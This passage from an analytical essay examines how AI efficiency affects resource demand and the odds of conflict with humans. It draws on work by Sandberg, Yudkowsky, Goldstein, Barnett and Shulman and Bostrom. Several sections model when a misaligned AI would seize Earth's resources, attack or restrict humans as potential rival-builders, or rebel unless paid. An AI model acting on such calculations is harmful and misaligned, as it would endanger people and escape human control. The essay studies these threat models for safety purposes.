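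An agent that wants all its matter in one place can still want a great deal of it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculated how much matter a civilisation could bring home. If it sent ships out at nearly the speed of light and used part of the matter they found to push the rest back, about 8% of the reachable mass would arrive. That is 2,700 times the mass of the civilisation's own supercluster, a group of many galaxies. The result assumes that all matter, including dark matter, can serve as fuel. Otherwise, the yield is at least a hundred times smaller.

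Milan Ćirković draws a more useful contrast, between civilisations that expand and civilisations that optimise what they already have. An agent might optimise because its goal is modest, or because research is currently an easier way to get more output than expansion is. An outside observer could not tell these two agents apart while efficiency was still improving. Once efficiency reached its physical limit, the second agent would start to expand and the one with the modest goal would not.

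Smart's hypothesis would also explain why we see no aliens, but that is weak evidence for it. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that such explanations have to hold for practically every civilisation, because we could still see some aliens if even 1% were exceptions. It also finds that, given how little we know about the origins of life and intelligence, we could easily be alone in the observable universe, in which case we would see no aliens whether or not Smart is right.

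### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues describe an agent that takes resources early and uses them very late. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation. Landauer's minimum is proportional to temperature, and the radiation that fills space is cooling as the universe expands. The radiation is now at about 3 K and will level off at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years. A joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

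Sandberg and colleagues accept that the real gain would be smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects replace heat as the main cause of errors, so further cooling helps less. The universe reaches that temperature in about 270 billion years, when each joule could erase roughly 300 million times as many bits as it can now. The agent would also gain by computing slowly, because its own waste heat would warm it less. If that heat determines its temperature, using a fixed stock of energy 10,000 times more slowly lets it erase ten times as many bits.

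An agent with a bounded utility function might then need very little. With a gain of 10³⁰ from waiting, converting the Earth's mass to energy would support more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. Sandberg and colleagues think that such "stay at home" civilisations might be common, though they would be taking a risk if expansive neighbours existed. For an agent that always wants more, waiting multiplies the computation it could get from every other planet by the same factor, so it has at least as much reason to take them.

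During the wait, this agent would use almost no energy, because each joule it saved could power 10³⁰ times as much computation later. Anyone who inferred from this low use that the agent had modest goals would be badly wrong.

Whether an agent would wait depends on its patience. At a discount rate of 1% a year, even a 10³⁰-fold gain justifies waiting only about 6,900 years. Sandberg and colleagues reply that an advanced civilisation could pause its minds, so that the wait would seem instantaneous to them.

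Waiting also doesn't leave the resources free for others. Sandberg and colleagues expect the sleeping civilisation to leave machines running to stop invaders and younger civilisations from using up its matter. These machines might, for example, prevent anyone else from launching self-copying probes.

Bennett and colleagues think the physical argument for waiting is mistaken. Erasing a bit uses up order, which they define as how far a system is from maximum disorder. One bit of order erases one bit of information at any temperature. If the agent has a hot object and a cold one, an engine running between them can power the erasures and put the resulting disorder into the cold object, so none of it has to go into the sky. The universe is still full of such temperature differences, and the agent can use them now without losing any computation later.

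On their account, waiting becomes worthwhile only after the agent controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all the differences within it. Even then, it could trap some of the background radiation in insulated boxes and run engines on the temperature difference between the boxes and its other matter. A cooling sky therefore gives an agent an extra reason to take matter, even matter with no usable energy of its own.

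The reply is convincing for the universe as it is now, although Bennett and colleagues say their model leaves out much of real cosmology. The reply changes when an agent would use its resources, but in both accounts an agent that wants as much computation as possible begins by taking control of everything within reach.

### What waste heat can reveal

Astronomers can look for large-scale energy use because energy that does work ends up as heat. If a swarm of collectors absorbs all of a star's light and stores none of it, the swarm must emit the same amount of power, mostly as infrared, whether its computers run at Landauer's limit or are as wasteful as today's. A search for waste heat therefore measures resource use, R, but doesn't directly measure efficiency. Very efficient computers might still be harder to find, since they work best with cold radiators, which emit at longer wavelengths.

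Sandberg and colleagues think observation has already ruled out the large-scale use of such swarms to save starlight. They also looked at how an agent might preserve matter for later. Moving a galaxy out of the way of a collision, for instance, could give off 500 trillion times as much light as the Sun for a billion years. Astronomers see nothing like this, which is evidence against nearby agents that collect or protect mass on such a scale. It isn't evidence against agents that care only about their own galaxy, or that spread widely without trying to keep their territory together.

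An agent could also control a galaxy and leave its stars shining. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that starlight carries away less than 0.1% of a typical star's mass over its lifetime, so an agent able to convert mass directly into energy would lose little by letting the stars burn. Even a perfect survey of waste heat would not detect the matter this agent was saving.

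## Whether efficiency makes conflict with humans milder or sharper

Even an AI that wants as much matter and energy as it can get might leave humans alone, because they depend on so little of either. Earth has about three millionths of the Solar System's mass. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the physicist Frank Tipler similarly holds that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will have no reason to bother humanity. Efficiency seems to strengthen the case, since an AI that gets more from every joule can more easily do without Earth's energy.

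Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take both Earth and the rest of space. Having resources elsewhere will lead it to leave Earth alone only if stripping the planet uses more resources than it yields. They put the chemical energy in living things at about 10⁸ joules per square metre of land, roughly ten days' sunlight. Over all the land on Earth, that is about what the Sun emits in 40 millionths of a second, but still slightly more than Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-powered probes need to reach one more galaxy.

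### A small share of the sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up by letting Earth keep its daylight. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking the AI for that light to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to a stranger without a reason.

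The analogy is imperfect, because humans would be asking to keep something they already have. Many people who wouldn't give a stranger $77 also wouldn't steal $77 from one. But this difference protects humans only if the AI objects to taking what is theirs, and the size of the Solar System gives it no reason to object.

Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want to keep humans alive, it wouldn't need a large Solar System. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is about 17 times the average power the world's data centres drew in 2024, but about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

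Leaving a gap in the collectors for Earth is harder than it looks from Yudkowsky's fraction, because Earth moves. Earth covers (r/D)² ÷ 4 of a sphere around the Sun, where r is Earth's radius and D is its distance from the Sun. This gives Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A permanent gap along Earth's whole orbit covers r/D of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost 100,000 times as much.

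Both figures treat the Sun as a point. To leave the Sun's whole disc visible from Earth, collectors at Mercury's distance would need a gap covering about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere if it moves with Earth, or about 0.7% if it stays permanently open along Earth's whole orbit. More collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch most of the light that misses the planet, so the AI might still lose little light, but it would have to build and steer them.

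To spare Earth, the AI would have to keep directing its waste heat away from the planet, as well as let a little sunlight through. If the collectors absorbed nearly all the sunlight and radiated the same power evenly as infrared, Earth would receive about as much infrared as it now receives sunlight. Together with the sunlight coming through the gap, this would make Earth too hot to live on.

### What efficiency does to the cost of sparing Earth

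How much the AI minds losing a small share depends on its utility function. Suppose it controls all the Sun's power and produces output Y with it. Leaving a share f for humans lowers its output by f × Y, and each unit of that output is worth u′(Y), so

utility lost ≈ f·Y·u′(Y)

A 1% gain in efficiency changes this loss by 1 − η percent, where η is the curvature, just as it changes the value of a unit of resource in the one-agent model. The loss grows with efficiency if η is below 1, stays the same if η is 1 and shrinks if η is above 1.

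The table uses Yudkowsky's fraction for f and counts the Sun's whole output as one unit of resource.

| Utility function | Utility lost at A = 1 | Utility lost at A = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2√Y | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| ln Y | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| −1/Y | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 − e^(−Y) | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵¹ |

Now suppose the AI cares very slightly about humans keeping their planet, and that this is worth 10⁻⁹ to it at every level of efficiency. At A = 1, all five agents spare Earth. The agent with utility Y stops doing so when its efficiency passes 2.2, and the one with 2√Y when it passes about 5. The other three continue to spare Earth however efficient they become. The dividing line is η = 1, which also determines whether efficiency raises an agent's demand for resources when the cost of resources is fixed. An AI whose demand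 rises with efficiency therefore also needs a stronger reason to leave humans alone as it becomes more efficient.

Better technology also lets an AI that cares slightly about humans keep them alive with fewer resources. Human bodies need about 800 gigawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing food would take many times more, but artificial habitats could still use far less sunlight than Earth does. An AI that cares whether humans survive, but not where, might move them to such habitats and take Earth.

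### When taking Earth is costly or risky

Humans may resist, and overcoming them takes resources too. If a conflict uses up a share g of the AI's output, the AI loses g·Y·u′(Y) in utility. This is the earlier formula with g in place of f, so the AI gains from fighting if f is larger than g. That holds whatever the curvature of its utility function and however efficient its production is. Efficiency matters only if it changes f or g, for example if better weapons lower g.

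An AI that won a war, however, would keep receiving Earth's sunlight after the war ended. At a discount rate of 1% a year, receiving that sunlight forever is worth 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the Sun's yearly output, or about 1.4 seconds of output. In that time the Sun gives off nearly a million times as much energy as humanity uses in a year, so the AI could use an enormous amount of energy on the war and still come out ahead. Without discounting, five billion years of Earth's sunlight is worth more than two years of the Sun's output.

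The danger of losing is a much stronger deterrent. Suppose a failed attack would leave the AI with nothing. An agent with utility Y should then attack for the sunlight only if its chance of failure is below one in 2.2 billion, and an agent with utility 2√Y only if it is below half that. Efficiency doesn't change these thresholds, because it raises the value of the sunlight to be gained and of what the AI already has in the same proportion. But for the agent with utility 1 − e^(−Y), greater efficiency lowers the highest acceptable risk, from 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at A = 1 to 2 × 10⁻¹³ at A = 10.

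Earth's tiny share of the sunlight is therefore a reason not to fight over it, unless the AI is practically certain to win. Yudkowsky's argument is about superintelligences, and it is much weaker for an AI that humans could still seriously damage.

### While the AI still depends on Earth

The tiny value of f also depends on the AI already controlling the rest of the Sun's output. An AI that hasn't left Earth needs land, power stations and chip factories that people own and use. Humans then hold most of what it could get, so f is closer to one than to a billionth. If expansion into space later becomes easy, Earth's resources will matter less to the AI, but it would first have to get through the period before that.

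An AI can also harm humans without taking anything of theirs, because nearly all the energy used by computers on Earth ends up as heat. Extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, or roughly 60 times humanity's present energy use, would warm the planet by about 0.7°C, and 10% would warm it by about 7°C. Greater efficiency reduces this warming only if rebound stays below 100%.

### Comparative advantage and the price of labour

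Some people expect trade to protect humans even if AI becomes better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain if each specialises in the work for which it gives up least. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers might offer humans something, perhaps a vaccine formula, in exchange for maintaining its servers, so that it can keep working on primes.

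But Alice hires Betty because she can't do two jobs at once. An AI can copy itself, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so hiring a human saves it only the computing power that a copy would need. If Alice could run a copy of herself for $100 an hour, she would pay Betty no more than $50 for the tax return. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages in general converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker.

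This links human wages to the efficiency of AI. Sharma roughly estimates that matching a human brain takes about 10 kilowatts at today's efficiency. Measured in energy, a person's work would then be worth up to a hundred times the 100 watts that the body uses. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would bring the value of that work down to what the body uses. If hardware efficiency improves at Epoch AI's figure of roughly 40% a year, that would take about 14 years. The comparison is crude because it leaves out the cost of building the computers, which would keep wages higher. It also leaves out the land and energy needed to grow food, so wages would stop covering people's needs sooner.

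Comparative advantage still holds in such an economy, but a trade can benefit both sides and still leave one unable to buy food. Yudkowsky notes that the simple arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work didn't always earn enough to cover their hay, and owners sent many of them to glue factories. Cows are still numerous because nobody can yet make milk and beef more cheaply without them, and better technology could change that. People keep many of the remaining horses because they enjoy having them.

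Yudkowsky also mentions the European settlers who took land from Native Americans instead of trading with them for what they could produce on it. The settlers could gain more from the land than from its owners' labour. An AI compares human labour with land and sunlight in the same way. Efficiency makes land and sunlight more productive for the AI and lowers what it would pay for human labour.

### Bidding for land, energy and chips

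Humans could also lose access to resources in a peaceful market. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, models an economy that produces goods with human labour, machine labour and a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. People and machines both consume part of what the economy produces, so supporting more of one can leave less for the other. According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek thinks superintelligent entities could command a growing share of scarce resources, and most people could end up with less than they need to survive.

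Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, works through the effect on wages with a standard production function:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is labour (including AI workers that can replace humans), K is capital, and W is land, which stays fixed. The exponents add up to 1. If c is 0.1, each doubling of labour and capital lowers wages by about 7%, because every worker has less land to work with. Increasing both a thousandfold halves wages.

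Better technology, by contrast, raises wages. In this model, doubling A doubles them, which is enough to offset the effect of the thousandfold increase in labour and capital. Barnett accepts that innovation may keep wages stable or rising for many years after AI can do every job. But A can't grow for ever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As technology approaches its physical limits, further growth in the number of AIs will push wages down.

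Wages in a purely human economy can't stay below subsistence, because people starve and labour becomes scarcer. If AIs can replace humans, wages can instead fall as low as the cost of running an AI. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

Whether efficiency helps workers therefore depends on what becomes more efficient. A rise in A in Barnett's formula makes human and AI labour equally more productive. An improvement that only lets AIs run on less energy increases how far wages can fall and doesn't help human workers.

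Low wages needn't make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, because they also earn income from investments. When AIs bid up the price of farmland, food becomes more expensive, but anyone who owns farmland becomes richer. The people most at risk are those who own little and receive no support. In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek calls "post-scarcity" a misnomer, because even cheap resources have prices.

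The memory-chip shortage of 2026 is a small present-day example, although the bidders are companies, not AIs. AI companies need memory for their data centres, and phone makers need it for phones. The AI companies have nothing against people who buy cheap phones, but those buyers lose out if they can't pay as much for memory. Using memory more efficiently would ease the shortage only if the AI companies didn't use the whole saving to run more AI.

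### Dividing resources without a war

Wages and investments protect people only while the AI respects their property. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that an agent will trade only as long as trade brings it more than force would.

Both sides can gain by avoiding war, though, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Goldstein analyses this in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* with a standard bargaining model. An AI and humanity dispute a stock of resources. War destroys a fraction d of it, and the winner gets the rest. If the AI wins with probability p, it expects p(1 − d) from war and humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the stock, each side expects 40% of the original amount. Any deal that gives both of them more than 40% is better for both than fighting.

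Goldstein counts only resources. An AI with diminishing returns would accept less than 40%, because a certain share is worth more to it than a gamble with the same average. Suppose its output is A times its share of the stock. This is the smallest certain share it would prefer to war in the same example:

| Utility function | A = 1 | A = 10 | A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2√Y | 20% | 20% | 20% |
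| 1 − e^(−Y) | 32% | 7% | 0.7% |

For the agents with constant curvature, efficiency doesn't change the share they would accept instead of fighting, because it multiplies the output from a victory and from a deal by the same factor. An agent whose utility has a ceiling will accept a much smaller share when it is more efficient. At A = 100, a share of 0.7% brings it halfway to its maximum utility, which is at least as much as it could expect from a war at even odds.

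*Risk-Averse AIs* uses the same effect to argue that humans could pay misaligned AIs not to rebel. If an AI maximises a total and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. With a square-root utility function, it would still want a quarter. In the paper's example, an AI with utility 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars, would settle for about $394, even if it thought humans were only 51% likely to keep their promise. If it discounts future payments by 10% a year, that is equivalent to about ten cents a day.

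For an AI of this kind, the necessary payment is

payment = −ln(1 − p/q) ÷ α

where p is the chance that rebellion succeeds, q is the chance that humans pay as promised, and α is the number in the utility function's exponent, here 0.01. Suppose that q is 95% and that a tenfold gain in efficiency then raises α to 0.1.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment before the gain | Payment after the gain |
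|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 | $7 |
| 90% | $294 | $29 |
| 94% | $455 | $46 |
| 95% or more | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

As an AI becomes more efficient, humans can offer it fewer dollars, but the same progress may make rebellion more likely to succeed. The payment needed stays modest until the AI is as sure of winning as it is of being paid, and then no offer works. A long record of cheap, successful deals would therefore be poor evidence that the next, more capable AI will accept one. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that payment may fail with extremely powerful AIs and suggests making deals with weaker ones first, for example paying them to reveal their real goals or to help align their successors.

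### Trade as a continuing payment

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs earn such payments by giving them the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They illustrate the benefit with a game. A side that attacks first gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing, while two sides that attack each other get 1,000 each. Without trade, each side has a reason to attack no matter what the other does. If they trade instead, each side gets 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than it could have gained by attacking.

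Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. That holds only if the discount rate is low enough. If each exchange is worth more than 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to less than 5,000. An AI that trades with humans every day can therefore discount the future by almost 20% a year before the total falls short of 5,000, while one that trades once a year can discount it by only 0.06%.

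Efficiency affects the game by changing the value of what the AI could seize and its gain from each exchange. If better technology doubles the value of what the AI could seize but leaves its gain from each exchange at 3, the AI needs twice as many exchanges to make peace worthwhile. If both double, the number of exchanges it needs stays the same.

Humans also need to have something left to sell. Trade in resources lasts only until each resource belongs to whoever values it most, so Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal depends in the long run on human labour. They think human labour could stay valuable for a long time, and cite evidence that trade makes peace more likely. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. But both groups were human, so they needed as much food as each other and couldn't copy themselves.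 The evidence is encouraging for AIs of roughly human ability and much less so for AIs that could replace every human worker while using less energy.

### Efficiency as a shift in power

Goldstein argues that bargains often fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose humans have a 90% chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance next year, because the AI will be able to do much more with the same hardware. The disputed resources produce one unit of income a year for two years, and war destroys a fifth of this. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.72 a year, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI can give them at most all of the first year's income, and next year it needs to offer only the 0.08 they could expect from a war then. That adds up to at most 1.08, so humans do better by attacking now.

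Both sides would prefer a binding agreement that gave humans, say, 1.5 of the two units. But nothing would force the stronger AI to honour it next year. The AI may also foresee the attack and strike first.

Wars also start because the two sides disagree about who would win, and efficiency makes an AI's strength harder to judge. People can count its chips and measure the electricity it uses, but a better algorithm can make it much more capable without changing either. Goldstein adds that test scores don't show how likely an AI is to win a war, and that there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from.

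Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth. A cap is hard to negotiate with an AI that wants to improve itself, because any improvement humans allow makes the AI stronger in the next negotiation.

If the gap in power becomes very large, the stronger side has no reason to bargain, because war destroys almost nothing it values. An AI with a ceiling on its utility may also gain almost nothing from victory, but even a tiny gain is reason enough to fight if it loses nothing and risks nothing by fighting. Humans could deliberately give it something to lose. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over.

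### Humans as potential rivals

An AI may have a reason to attack humans other than taking their land or energy, because people who have built one superintelligence might build another with different goals. Suppose that leaving humans free carries a one-in-a-billion chance that such a rival will take everything from the first AI. Removing that risk is worth about twice as much as Earth's sunlight to an agent with utility Y, and almost 5,000 times as much as that sunlight to the agent with utility 1 − e^(−Y) and an efficiency of 10.

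Greater efficiency makes the second agent care less about extra sunlight, but it also brings the agent closer to its maximum utility, so the agent has slightly more to lose. An AI with modest goals could therefore still consider humans dangerous, even after better technology has almost completely satisfied those goals.

An AI wouldn't necessarily have to kill humans. It could instead monitor chip factories or restrict computing. Better technology would probably make this easier, but it would also make killing easier, and an AI that cared nothing for humans would choose whichever method took fewer resources and was safer for it. Goldstein also doubts that a war between humans and AIs would stay limited. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare civilians or cities, partly because both sides have them, but an AI may have neither.

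### Minds that can do more with less

Conflict over resources could arise even with AIs that have good values. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider conscious AIs whose welfare matters morally. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being from resources than any human can. A digital mind might need less energy, think thousands of times faster or feel more intense pleasure. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much digital life as human life.

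Efficiency then strengthens the super-beneficiaries' moral claim to resources. On a simple utilitarian view, which aims for the greatest total well-being, humans should give them everything and die out once humans are no longer useful. An AI that held this view could want humans' resources out of concern for other minds.

Many moral views reject that conclusion. Some don't require people to give up everything they own to others who would benefit more, and some allow communities to favour their own members. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppression. They also show that ordinary principles of equality could be enough to harm humans. If every digital mind had the same right to a basic income as a human, and digital minds could copy themselves freely, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live.

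Diminishing returns don't solve this problem. Each digital mind may need very little and gain almost nothing from having more, but the saved resources can support additional minds, so the population can have an unlimited use for energy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans would probably restrict reproduction too if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

Diminishing returns make a compromise possible between humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary human purposes, it might be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because total wealth would be so much greater. If the resources were the Sun's output, the human share would be about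 220,000 times the sunlight Earth now intercepts.

Such an arrangement would be hard to maintain if digital minds vastly outnumbered humans and thought much faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve it. They admit that designing minds this way might be wrong in itself, even if the minds were happy with the result, since many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to accept the family's rules.
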